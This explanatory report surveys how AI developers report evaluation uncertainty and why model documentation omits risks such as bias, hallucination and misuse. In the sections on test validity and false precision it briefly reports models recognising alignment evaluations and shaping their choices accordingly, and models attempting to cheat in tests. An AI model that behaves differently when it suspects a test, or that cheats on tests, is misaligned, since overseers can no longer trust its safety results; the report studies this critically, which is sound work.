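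Readers shouldn't have to work out what a paper's error bars mean. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks researchers to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation (the spread of individual results) or a standard error (the uncertainty of their average). These questions are in the conference's paper checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces.

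AI companies do not always follow this practice. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticises Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, for publishing scores with an unlabelled "±". Anthropic has labelled some of its charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves unclear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. One standard error either side of a score gives only about a 68% interval, so readers who take it for a 95% interval will be overconfident. Anthropic presumably knows how to label error bars, since Miller works there and the company has summarised his recommendations on its website.

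### Comparing two models

A clinic choosing between two models mainly wants to know whether one is better. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 questions, and model A gets 80% right and model B 78%. If the clinic treats the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference is 3.6 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 5.6 points in A's favour to 1.6 in B's.

The developer can get a more precise result by comparing the answers question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose both models were right on 750 questions and wrong on 170, only A was right on 50, and only B was right on 30. The models did equally well on 920 questions, so the comparison depends on the other 80. The margin of error shrinks to about 1.7 points, and the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.7 points in A's favour. The clinic can use this comparison only if the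 developer publishes the paired result or each model's score on each question.

Miller uses two imaginary models, Dreadnought and Galleon, to show how counting wins can mislead. Dreadnought beats Galleon by about 3 points on a coding test and on MGSM, but loses by 2.5 points on a mathematics test. The confidence intervals for the paired differences include zero for both of Dreadnought's wins, so either could be chance. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, partly because the mathematics test has 5,000 questions and the coding test has 164.

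Leaderboards make small differences look even more definite by turning them into ranks. In the workshop paper *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) give each model a range of ranks instead. They test every pair of models and count how many are significantly better or worse than each one. If three of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, that model could rank anywhere from fourth to sixth.

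They tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent, the 15 models fell into a clear order. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects a user might ask about, the same answers gave overlapping uncertainty ranges, and three models could have been fourth. The clear order applies only to that set of questions, so the overlapping ranges are a better guide to new subjects.

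The choice of model also depends on the subject. Neuhof and Benjamini could separate the models into several groups in clinical knowledge, but nearly all were equivalent in virology. They also point out that a large test can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so they suggest deciding how large a difference matters, such as 2 points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it.

### How often developers publish a margin

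Researchers do not often report uncertainty estimates. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

The audits described earlier give no comparable figure for release documents. *Evaluation Cards* covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, but its format makes the margin of error optional, and the study does not count how often one was supplied. It does show that readers seldom get the information they would need to estimate variation between runs themselves. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing, although for most tests the study looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both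 the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings, and the developers' entries included none.

A zero for every developer is suspicious. The database gets many of its results from leaderboards and automatic converters, so a temperature a developer gave in a footnote might never have reached it. The figures show what the public record lacks in usable form, which may be more than developers left out.

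Independent results could reveal some of the uncertainty that developers leave out, but 98.2% of the pairings had results from only one party. The study could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Sampling error cannot explain that gap if they all used the same 500 problems, and variation between runs is unlikely to be so large. The organisations probably used different settings or marked the answers differently.

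Safety claims often pose a more basic problem because there may be no number to put a margin of error on. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims tend to come with the least evidence. Developers of an ordinary benchmark often publish the questions, but for a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, readers may get only a summary percentage. When a company states that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons "above threshold", it almost never publishes the test procedure or its reasons for choosing the threshold. This is the researchers' own assessment, based partly on transparency indexes, and they did not count documents.

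They want researchers to list every safety claim in a paper with its scope, its evidence and any uncertainty that a percentage doesn't capture, such as whether the developer has changed the model since the test. If outsiders cannot check the evidence even in confidence, the claim should be weaker. A company could still mention such a test as background, but could not use it to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

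Release documents differ in whether they report uncertainty, though the sample examined here is too small to support a percentage. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the reports for Claude 3 and GPT-4o gave benchmark results as single numbers. OpenAI's 2026 release page introducing *GPT-6 Astra* does the same, with 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics test, 99.9% on a reasoning test and 100% on a cybersecurity test. But OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 noted which differences between models were statistically significant. Leaving out uncertainty matters even for a perfect score, because a model that solved every task in a 20-task test could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

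### Doubts that no interval covers

A precise score can still be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that reliability depends on what people ask a model to do, and how often. So the model with a 2% error rate on mostly English messages would have a 6% error rate at a clinic where half the messages are in Spanish. Testing it on more messages with the same mix of languages as before would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

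They also prefer to estimate the chance that a model will get through a given number of future tasks without failing. Even a 1% rate of serious errors would give the clinic only a 5% chance of getting through a week of 300 replies without one. Their method treats each task as a fresh session, so it does not suit a model that remembers earlier conversations.

Validity is harder to establish when a model can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines some models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

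Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 test cases. The failure rate is 1%, with a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the cases, only 400 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If all 100 failures were among those 400, the failure rate there would be 25%. This is the worst case, and the suspicion may have made no difference, but the reported margin would be the same either way.

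Readers need an estimate of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a related measurement, from a process that uses interpretability tools to look for signs of what the model is internally treating as true. In 43% of the transcripts, there was evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Readers therefore know that they should trust the safety results less, but not by how much.

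### When a model doesn't know

A nurse who reads a model's draft reply has no confidence interval for it and can judge the model's confidence only from the tone. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A model that scores 80% may be well calibrated or not calibrated at all.

A simpler question is whether a model responds "I don't know" when it cannot give the correct answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience to test this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know" responses. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

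In autumn 2026, the firm's figures for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Suppose two models, one with a rate of 59% and the other 4%, both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about two. When they give an answer, the first is right 71% of the time and the second 97%. A model card that reported only accuracy would show 60% for both.

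The guessing rate can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines almost every question it would get wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on a list of results by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. The clinic therefore needs both the accuracy and the guessing rate, preferably for questions like those its own patients ask.

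### False precision

Some people object that margins of error make weak results look scientific. A reader who sees "80% ± 2.5" may conclude that the model's true ability is between 77.5% and 82.5%, even if the test has leaked into the training data or has little to do with the reader's work. Many developers distrust benchmarks, and an interval could make a number look more credible than they think it is. The interval can also misstate the sampling error it is meant to measure, as Bowyer and colleagues show for small tests and Miller shows for grouped questions.

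A score of 48 correct answers out of 60 looks more precise when reported as "80%" than as "80%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%" (Wilson's method). Leaving out the interval hides the uncertainty that is easiest to calculate, and it doesn't make the test more valid. A developer can avoid overclaiming by stating what the interval covers: "This interval allows for the choice of questions, but not for differences between exam questions and patients' messages."

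Evaluators who cannot quantify an error can still state its direction. When AISI counted how often models tried to cheat in its tests, it told readers to treat the counts as lower bounds because its automatic monitor might miss some attempts. It did not give the size of the error, but readers who know the counts may be too low will not mistake a low count for proof of good behaviour.

The objection is more persuasive for tests that are clearly not a random sample. If a red team spends a week inventing attacks and 12 of 400 succeed, the success rate is 3% and the formula gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points. But the testers chose those attacks, probably building on the ones that had nearly worked, and real attackers will choose others, so the 3% is not an estimate for any larger set of attacks. The developer should publish the count, describe how the testers chose the attacks and how long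 they had, and leave out the margin.

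## Reasons of knowledge and means: developers who say they cannot measure or write it

Developers who leave out an error bar could usually have calculated one from results they already had. But some developers say they don't know how to measure misuse, bias or invented facts. Two studies from 2026 asked developers about this, one in interviews and the other in a survey.

### Who took part

Tang and colleagues found their 17 developers through personal contacts, posts on LinkedIn and Discord, and messages to people with popular models on Hugging Face. All of them were in the US or the EU because of ethics-board restrictions. Nine also let the researchers analyse their documentation. Fourteen fine-tuned existing models, one distilled them (trained a small model to imitate a larger one), and two had trained a base model. The interviews are therefore good evidence about people who adapt open-weight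 models, but weak evidence about the laboratories that release flagship models.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of documentation probably care about it more than most developers do. Developers who have never thought about documentation may have a simpler reason for leaving things out than any given in the interviews. The researchers also don't report how many developers gave each reason, so they can show that a reason exists but not how common it is.

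Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, tried to reach a wider group. They collected data on all 505,277 active language models on Hugging Face, traced them to 90,351 contributors, and found public email addresses for 5,981. In April and May 2026 they wrote to 697 of these "producers", 592 picked at random and 105 chosen because they had been active in the past six months. Fifty replied, or about 7%. They also surveyed 95 "consumers", people who had built Hugging Face models into applications on GitHub, with a response rate of about 5%.

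The number of random invitations was meant to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, but the margin depends on how many people reply. With 50 replies, it is about 14 points even at 95% confidence. The survey took 15 to 20 minutes, so developers too busy to write documentation may also have been too busy to answer it.

### Easy tests and hard ones

The developers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed doubted whether anyone could measure a risk and whether there was an accepted benchmark for testing for it.

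One developer worked on a model that takes images and text. He tested it on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age, because it was easy to add to his code and other teams had used it, so he could compare scores. He did not report how often the model hallucinated, or made things up. He rarely saw companies use benchmarks for hallucination, and concluded that it was a very hard problem in his field.

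Another developer, who fine-tuned language models for research, said he would pick "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". For him that was reliability, which researchers already knew how to measure. He called toxicity and bias "way too hard" and compared them to sarcasm, which differs between cultures. Tang and colleagues answer that research has shown ways to measure toxicity and bias across cultures, so his choice had more to do with the tests' perceived difficulty than their actual difficulty.

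The evaluations that are easiest to run may not give readers the information they need. For example, a newspaper that wants to caption its photographs would learn little from a FairFace score about how often the model will name the wrong person.

A developer of a storytelling model had a better case. He knew of no good benchmark for stories, and he left out the standard benchmarks because nobody needs a mathematics score to choose a model for writing stories. Both reasons are sound. But he checked his own progress by giving each version the same prompt and comparing the stories, and he could have published the prompt and two of the stories. That would have taken a few minutes and let readers judge for themselves.

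### Guesses about misuse

Misuse seemed even harder to measure. A developer who fine-tuned an image generator told Tang and colleagues that predicting its misuse was "a speculative guess" because anyone could download it. He had tried testing the model with his own colleagues, but that didn't seem systematic enough to him. So he often asked his company's lawyers, who told him about kinds of misuse he had not thought of.

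His difficulty combines the question of how many people will attempt a misuse with the question of how often the model will comply. Nobody can say how many people will ask an image generator for a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe. But a developer can make 200 such requests and count how often the model complies, without predicting anything. Lawyers, who may know what has gone wrong elsewhere, and public records of AI incidents can help with the first question, but neither can replace the test. If many developers rely on lawyers, that may be one reason so many misuse sections are lists of prohibitions.

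Running such a test well takes skill that many teams lack. A developer in an academic group said the people who build models are not necessarily trained to evaluate them for harm and "don't really know where to start". Members of his team had looked for problems by chatting with their model. He wanted to know what kinds of hallucination occurred and how often, but without a systematic process the team could only warn readers that such models are prone to hallucination.

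The developer who used FairFace had more help. His organisation's ethics team approached the developers, tried to get the model to produce offensive content, and helped write the section on bias, risks and limitations, the only section the developers had not written themselves. Tang and colleagues conclude that high-quality reporting is possible with adequate resources and institutional backing. The academic group, then, mainly lacked people who knew how to look for such problems, and a new benchmark alone would not have provided that expertise.

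This explanation is convincing for a hobbyist or a small research group, but much less so for a large laboratory that already employs people to test its models for bias and misuse.

### Ten barriers

Ajibode and colleagues asked producers how often each of ten barriers kept them from documenting a model completely.

| Barrier | Always or often | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 17.9% |
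| Technical complexity of capturing all details | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 59.0% |
| Uncertainty about safe or appropriate disclosure | 17.9% | 66.7% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for this model | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| Dataset details are proprietary | 12.8% | 59.0% |
| Tools do not adequately support documentation | 12.8% | 69.2% |
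| Competitive concerns | 12.8% | 82.1% |
| Base model details are proprietary | 10.3% | 74.4% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 65.7% for time pressure and 40.0% for technical complexity. The percentages in the table fit 39 respondents rather than all 50 (25 out of 39 is 64.1%), while those in the text fit 35 (23 out of 35 is 65.7%). Thirty-five producers replied to the random invitations, so the text may contain figures from an earlier count. Time pressure comes first either way, but even if the 39 were a perfect random sample, the true share of producers who cite it could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 77%.

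Only 22.0% of producers reported providing complete documentation for 81–100% of their models, and 54.0% reported doing so for at least 41%. These figures are the producers' own estimates and may be too high.

Time pressure explains why documentation is thin, but not why it is thinner on some subjects than on others. Liang and colleagues found that sections on training are much more common than sections on limitations. Deadlines could produce this difference if developers also tend to do the easiest part first, and the interviews suggest that some do.

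The survey can't show how common the measurement problem is, because none of the ten barriers it listed was a lack of tests or of people trained to run them. The closest was technical complexity, on which producers split evenly. The barrier about tools concerns documenting a model, not testing it.

Ignorance of the risks doesn't fully explain the gaps either, since some producers evidently worry about bias when they reuse other people's models. When producers were asked for their three main worries about reuse, 32% chose hidden biases, which tied with two other worries as the most common answer. Among consumers, 20% chose hidden biases.

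Ajibode and colleagues also argue that information is often misplaced rather than missing. For example, 65.0% of producers put evaluation results in the README, while 37.7% of consumers expect to find them in the model card. On Hugging Face, the README and the model card are the same file, so some of the mismatch may come from people using different names for it. The finding is therefore weak evidence that readers overlook published results.

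### Old complaints and new ones

Developers were complaining about the time documentation takes well before the current generation of models. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a large technology company in the summer of 2020 and had each answer 51 questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one told them. In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (2022), Chang and Custis heard similar complaints from 24 practitioners, half of them at AI platform companies and the rest at large technology firms and consultancies. Some engineers said that documentation did not count towards their promotion. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury", and a startup's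 chief technology officer could not justify hiring a risk manager when the board would prefer another data scientist.

Tang and colleagues read this earlier research as showing that practitioners generally knew what to write but lacked time, clear guidance and support from managers. They argue that generative models have added a deeper problem, uncertainty about what a developer can know and ought to report. The older templates assumed that a team already had trustworthy test results to copy into a card. That assumption was reasonable for the smile detector but is less so for a model that writes stories. The developer of an open-weight model also seldom sees how others use it. Tang and colleagues also found uncertainty about how to run and report an evaluation, and about which party should document what.

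But the earlier studies contain more of this uncertainty than the contrast suggests. When Heger and colleagues asked whether there were tasks for which a dataset should not be used, five participants gave some version of "no". Others found it hard to think of future uses, and one protested that they could not predict the future. Most participants connected the questions with preventing harm only after prompting. Several of Chang and Custis's interviewees found questions about misuse particularly difficult, and one had shortened a template partly because some of its questions were hard to answer. A policy manager described a very large disconnect between people who work on AI every day and the harms it might cause. Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed 22 empirical studies of documentation, list limited ethical awareness among the main obstacles, along with poor incentives, poor communication and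 poor fit with existing work.

Practitioners did not know what to write about misuse in 2020 either. The participants in the study by Heger and colleagues may have encountered this problem early because a dataset, like a general-purpose model, can be used for purposes its makers never considered. The doubt now extends to test results, which seems new, since these used to be the easy part of the card to fill in.

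### "No accepted measure"

The developers' remarks about measurement imply that a careful developer should leave toxicity, hallucination and misuse out of the documentation. Their reasoning is that a responsible statement about a risk requires an accepted measure of it, that these risks have none, and that a bad number could mislead readers more than a blank would.

If "accepted" means only that a measure exists, the argument fails for several of these risks. A developer at a startup told Tang and colleagues that it was "technically possible" to measure hallucinations or bias and that he believed there were benchmarks for them. His company had prioritized efficiency, partly because it was easier to market.

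If "accepted" means that other companies use the measure, the argument is circular, because a measure can become widely used only if some company uses it first. The developer who saw few companies reporting hallucination benchmarks decided not to report one himself, which gave the next developer one fewer example.

The more serious doubt is whether the available tests measure the right thing. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate language model systems for stereotyping and demeaning content. Many public tests were available, including the stereotype tests StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two of the 12 had used any one of them. Five said they could not use any public test because none was useful enough for their purposes.

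One of them had examined a dataset that was supposed to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another kept finding mislabelled examples. Half were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because a model might have trained on the questions. All 12 had rejected tests that did not fit their system, such as general chat tests for a workplace product.

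This is good evidence that a developer can have sound reasons to distrust a public benchmark, but that developer may still have something to report. Many of the 12 had built their own tests from company data, and a company that can't release the data can still describe the test and give the result. Harvey and colleagues also found that some practitioners put off measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. People who read the documentation may still be able to prevent some of those harms. For example, a developer may be unable to improve a model's Spanish this year, but a clinic that knows about the errors can route Spanish messages to a person.

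Developers also apply a looser standard to favorable results. The startup developer didn't entirely trust leaderboard scores, but thought they could give users some first insights into what a model can do. A doubtful bias score, published with a warning, could be useful in the same way.

If a lack of measures were the main cause of gaps in documentation, similar models should have similar gaps, because their developers face the same scientific problem. Chae and colleagues found that the safety words in model cards depend more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical characteristics. That fits differences in staff, habits or priorities better than a shared inability to measure. This evidence is only indirect, though, because a card can contain the word "bias" without containing a measurement.

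A developer can also report disagreement about what counts as toxic. Tang and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and colleagues in which raters give every reading of an answer that they find reasonable, instead of choosing one. Suppose raters check 1,000 answers and find 20 toxic on every reasonable reading and another 40 toxic on only some. The developer can then report a rate of 2% to 6%, depending on the definition. Someone who thinks toxicity, like sarcasm, is open to interpretation should find this range more honest than a single figure, although it takes more of the raters' time.

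A developer with no test at all can still responsibly write "not tested". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the 2019 proposal's instruction on unknown risks and also asks for gaps in the test data, such as missing demographic groups. A line like "We have not tested how often this model invents facts" takes hardly any time and requires no benchmark or ethics team. A lack of measures or staff therefore cannot explain why a developer who knows about a risk leaves that line out.

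Some developers, however, do not know about the risk. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection cannot write that they did not test for it. As one practitioner told Chang and Custis, "we don't know what we don't know". An empty box headed "Risks" does little to help them. A platform could instead name the common risks and offer three answers for each: tested, with the result; tested, result not published; and not tested. A hobbyist could fill this in within a few minutes and would at least learn that prompt injection exists.

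## Reasons of interest and responsibility: developers who say it would hurt them, nobody wants it, or it is someone else's job

Some developers who know about a risk don't mention it in the documentation, even with a line such as "not tested". They think such a line would make the model look bad, that nobody would read it, that it could make them legally responsible, or that writing it is somebody else's job.

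### Looking bad

When Tang and colleagues asked a developer why his model card had no detailed limitations, he answered that everyone understands that language models are unpredictable, then asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". The startup developer who believed that tests for bias existed told them, "We are first to focus on efficiency", and said that checking the models' output for anything wrong could come later.

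Reuel and colleagues heard similar reasons in ten interviews about evaluations of social impact. A model designer at an American company said that such evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The designer added that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". An evaluation developer at a Canadian company said that firms avoid reporting environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

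Developers who say disclosure would hurt them have a real argument. Suppose one developer reports that its model makes serious errors in 11% of Spanish messages, while a competitor's model makes them in 15% but its card doesn't mention Spanish. A clinic that compares the two cards sees a problem only in the better model. Unless readers treat a missing error rate as a bad sign, each developer benefits from leaving its own out, even though readers would make better choices if both published.

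The interviews are modest evidence that developers think this way. Reuel and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but two worked or studied at universities and one worked for a civil society organisation. The interview guide also called for showing people charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations, and it included legal risk and "reputational/investor harm" as examples of barriers. People are more likely to give a reason that someone has just suggested to them. The model designer's remarks are harder to dismiss because they are unflattering to the speaker's own side.

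Environmental reporting provides a partial check. On the 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues used, the average for environmental costs at release fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, which had only four releases, to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Disagreement about what counts as bias cannot explain that fall, since energy use is a physical quantity. Developers may have found the figures embarrassing, or they may have wanted to hide from rivals how much computing power a model needed. Some data centre operators also won't disclose where their machines are, which makes the footprint harder to work out.

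Fear of embarrassment can also encourage reporting. Developers and outsiders reported most consistently on hate speech and other sensitive content. A university researcher told Reuel and colleagues that companies concentrate on toxic output because they worry about their reputations, and that bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to that worry. A chatbot that praises Hitler is more likely to make the news than a model that misunderstands Spanish-speaking patients. Concern for reputation may therefore lead developers to test for failures that would cause a scandal and neglect less visible ones that a clinic needs to know about.

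Developers may also fear going first most of all. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the makers of classifiers for child sexual abuse images had been "reluctant to be the first mover" despite calls for evidence that the tools worked. Rodriguez and colleagues praised OpenAI, which did go first. That is encouraging, but they advocate such disclosure, and their praise does not prove that customers will reward it.

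### A survey that seems to disagree

In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, competitive concerns had the lowest average score of the ten barriers to complete documentation, at 2.00 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Most respondents answered "never" or "rarely", but about four of the 39 answered "always", more than for any other barrier except time pressure.

The survey and the interviews conflict less than they appear to, because they covered different worries. Ajibode and colleagues explain competitive disadvantage as "helping rivals", and none of their ten barriers was that the documentation would make the model look bad. A developer who left out a bias result out of embarrassment could therefore truthfully answer that competitive concerns never stopped him.

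The samples may differ too. Nine of the 17 developers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed worked at least partly in industry. Ajibode and colleagues reached people with public email addresses, 64% of whom published one to five models a year, and many may have had nothing to sell. But developers don't need a commercial motive to leave out weaknesses, and ordinary pride may be enough. The developer who asked why anyone would share their weaknesses worked in academia and on his own, and his model had fewer than 100 downloads a month.

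Candour could widen the gap further, because "I ran out of time" is easier to admit than "it would have looked bad", even in a confidential survey. A survey respondent can tick a box and move on, whereas an interviewer who has seen the card can ask why a section is missing. Both reasons may also be true of the same person. The startup developer could honestly have ticked "time pressure", because he had spent his time on efficiency.

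The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that few developers of open-weight models withhold documentation for fear of helping rivals. It provides little evidence of how many do so to protect their image, and the interviews cannot be used to estimate that percentage.

### "They don't find it necessary"

A developer on an academic team that built a base model had written at length about ethical considerations, but he told Tang and colleagues that nobody in the open-source community ever gave him feedback on the section about bias and limitations. The developer who used the FairFace test was on a team that had even removed content from the training data when its owners objected. He said readers of the card thought its section on bias and limitations was good, "but they don't find it necessary".

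Other developers doubted that people read long model cards. The developer of the storytelling model noticed that his users skipped the documentation and asked him on Discord, a chat platform, what the model did and whether they needed to know anything else. A developer who fine-tuned an image generator disliked reading long cards himself and preferred to experiment.

Tang and colleagues connect this with the habits of open-source software, where documentation developed around what users needed to run and change the code. If users ask how to install a model but never about its biases, a volunteer with limited time will reasonably write the installation notes.

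The people who build applications with these models do care about documentation. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 37.5% of these consumers rated it critical when choosing a model, second only to the model's size (40.3%). Among producers, 47.5% rated documentation critical. Incomplete or unclear documentation was one of the three main worries about reuse for 31.6% of consumers and 18.0% of producers. The most common worry among consumers, at 42.1%, was that a model would not perform as claimed.

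Consumers who found gaps in the documentation searched GitHub, papers and forums, ran small tests, or gave up on the model. One wrote that they might "switch to a better-documented alternative". Another would not use a model for serious work if important doubts remained.

Developers hear nothing from users who decide against a model, though those users may already have added to its download count. Readers who find the limitations section useful have little reason to write either. A clinic that reads "unsuitable for advice on doses", for example, can send questions about doses to a nurse without contacting the developer. Developers would therefore see the same lack of comments whether readers ignored the section, relied on it or left because it lacked detail.

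The survey does not show that consumers want every decision-critical item. "Documentation" includes installation notes and example code, and some respondents may have had only those in mind. Only 8.6% said choosing a model was hard, while 40% said it was easy. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the ease to effective workarounds rather than adequate documentation, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 37.5% figure is also uncertain. It is consistent with 27 of 72 respondents, so even with a random sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 49%.

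These consumers were also programmers, who can test a model themselves. A clinic with no engineers needs the developer's results more and is less likely to appear in a survey of GitHub contributors. Developers are even less likely to hear from the people a model harms. For example, an older woman whose voicemail a model has garbled will not leave a comment on the model's Hugging Face page.

Developers do seem to respond to demand from paying customers. The startup developer told Tang and colleagues that his company tested models much more extensively for particular customers, who wanted proof that a model worked in their most important cases. For its open models, the company relied on standard benchmarks. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose more. However, a customer who wants proof that a model works may not ask how other people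 could abuse it.

Some developers write a limitations section without outside demand. The academic team whose limitations section got no feedback had members who cared about languages with little training data, and its documentation noted which language families remained underrepresented. The team also documented environmental effects systematically, because one member was dedicated to the subject.

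### "Who's liable?"

The developer of the storytelling model wondered whether its creator or its user would be liable if somebody misused its output. He wanted "a really broad MIT-style license". The MIT licence is an open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with the software and disclaims the developer's liability. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into all its model cards so that people would know "we are not liable for anything". According to Tang and colleagues, some developers did not want to document appropriate use in case doing so made them accountable for misuse.

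Developers understandably fear that what they write about misuse could be used against them in court. If a model card warns that criminals could use a voice generator for telephone scams, a victim's lawyer can quote the card as proof that the developer saw the danger and released the model anyway. A developer who left out the warning can claim never to have thought of the risk.

Product liability law gives this reasoning only limited support. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn people about a foreseeable danger. A danger is foreseeable if a reasonable manufacturer would have expected it, so a developer has a weak defence if it says it never thought of a danger as obvious as voice fraud. If the developer tested for the danger, a court can also order it to hand over its internal records of the tests, whether or not the card mentions them.

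A warning does not remove liability. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, states in its preamble that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning could therefore help a developer accused of failing to disclose a risk, but not one accused of releasing an unsafe product. It is less clear how these rules apply to model weights released for free, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Whether a warning raises or lowers a developer's legal risk will depend on the country, the harm and whether the developer is running a business.

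Future rules could make a developer's responsibility depend more on what it knows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that responsibility should depend on each party's contribution to a risk, knowledge of it, control over it and ability to prevent it, with the organisation using the system remaining primarily responsible. This seems fair, but a developer could respond by choosing not to look for risks. Regulators would also have to hold developers responsible for risks they should have known about, so that those who test carefully are not worse off for it.

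A broad licence cannot do everything the storytelling developer hoped, because it is an agreement between the developer and the model's users. A grandmother who loses her savings to a cloned voice never agreed to it. A developer can also disclaim liability in the licence and still report the test results in the model card, so the pasted disclaimer replaces information only if the developer adds nothing else.

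The same developer said that documentation "doesn't prevent any risk" because he has no control over who abuses the model. He is right that the card won't stop abusers, who will ignore it, but it can still help people who want to protect themselves, such as the bank with the voice login.

Fear of liability explains silence about training data better than it explains silence about a model's errors. One developer told Tang and colleagues that some of his data was under copyright and that distributing it could get him into legal trouble. Such developers may give the size of a dataset but leave out details that might be evidence that they broke the law. A sentence such as "this model makes errors when advising on doses" is not evidence of lawbreaking, and it may keep someone from being hurt.

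### Someone else's job

One developer acknowledged to Tang and colleagues that a model might treat men and women differently, but saw no need to report it because the dataset was public. "I don't do that and my colleagues don't do that," he said, and he supposed that others might be testing for specific biases. Publishing a dataset lets others look for bias, but few readers of a model card will search through millions of sentences.

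This view is older than today's generative models. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always in another part of the chain. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability and trace it partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that an engineer can use without knowing how they work inside.

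Modularity makes large systems possible, but it divides the knowledge needed to foresee harm. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an engineer who knows only one part of a system struggles to answer questions about bias in the data upstream or misuse downstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) describe the same diffusion of responsibility, but both cite Widder and Nafus for it, so they are not independent confirmation.

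Some division of labour is unavoidable because a base developer cannot test every product that people will build, and a deployer usually cannot inspect the training data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why an organisation may be unaware of a risk in a system it uses. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. The risk may also appear only when someone combines parts from different suppliers, so that no supplier could have found it by testing its own part.

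### A translation bias that nobody reports

One of the engineers interviewed by Widder and Nafus built machine translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project. The people who looked at his demonstrations cared about speed and accuracy, and he did not believe anyone would try to prove the output was biased. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he placed the "final responsibility" with the client who deployed the service. He was somewhat worried that his company's logo would be attached. Widder and Nafus had the impression that he was stating facts as he saw them, not making excuses.

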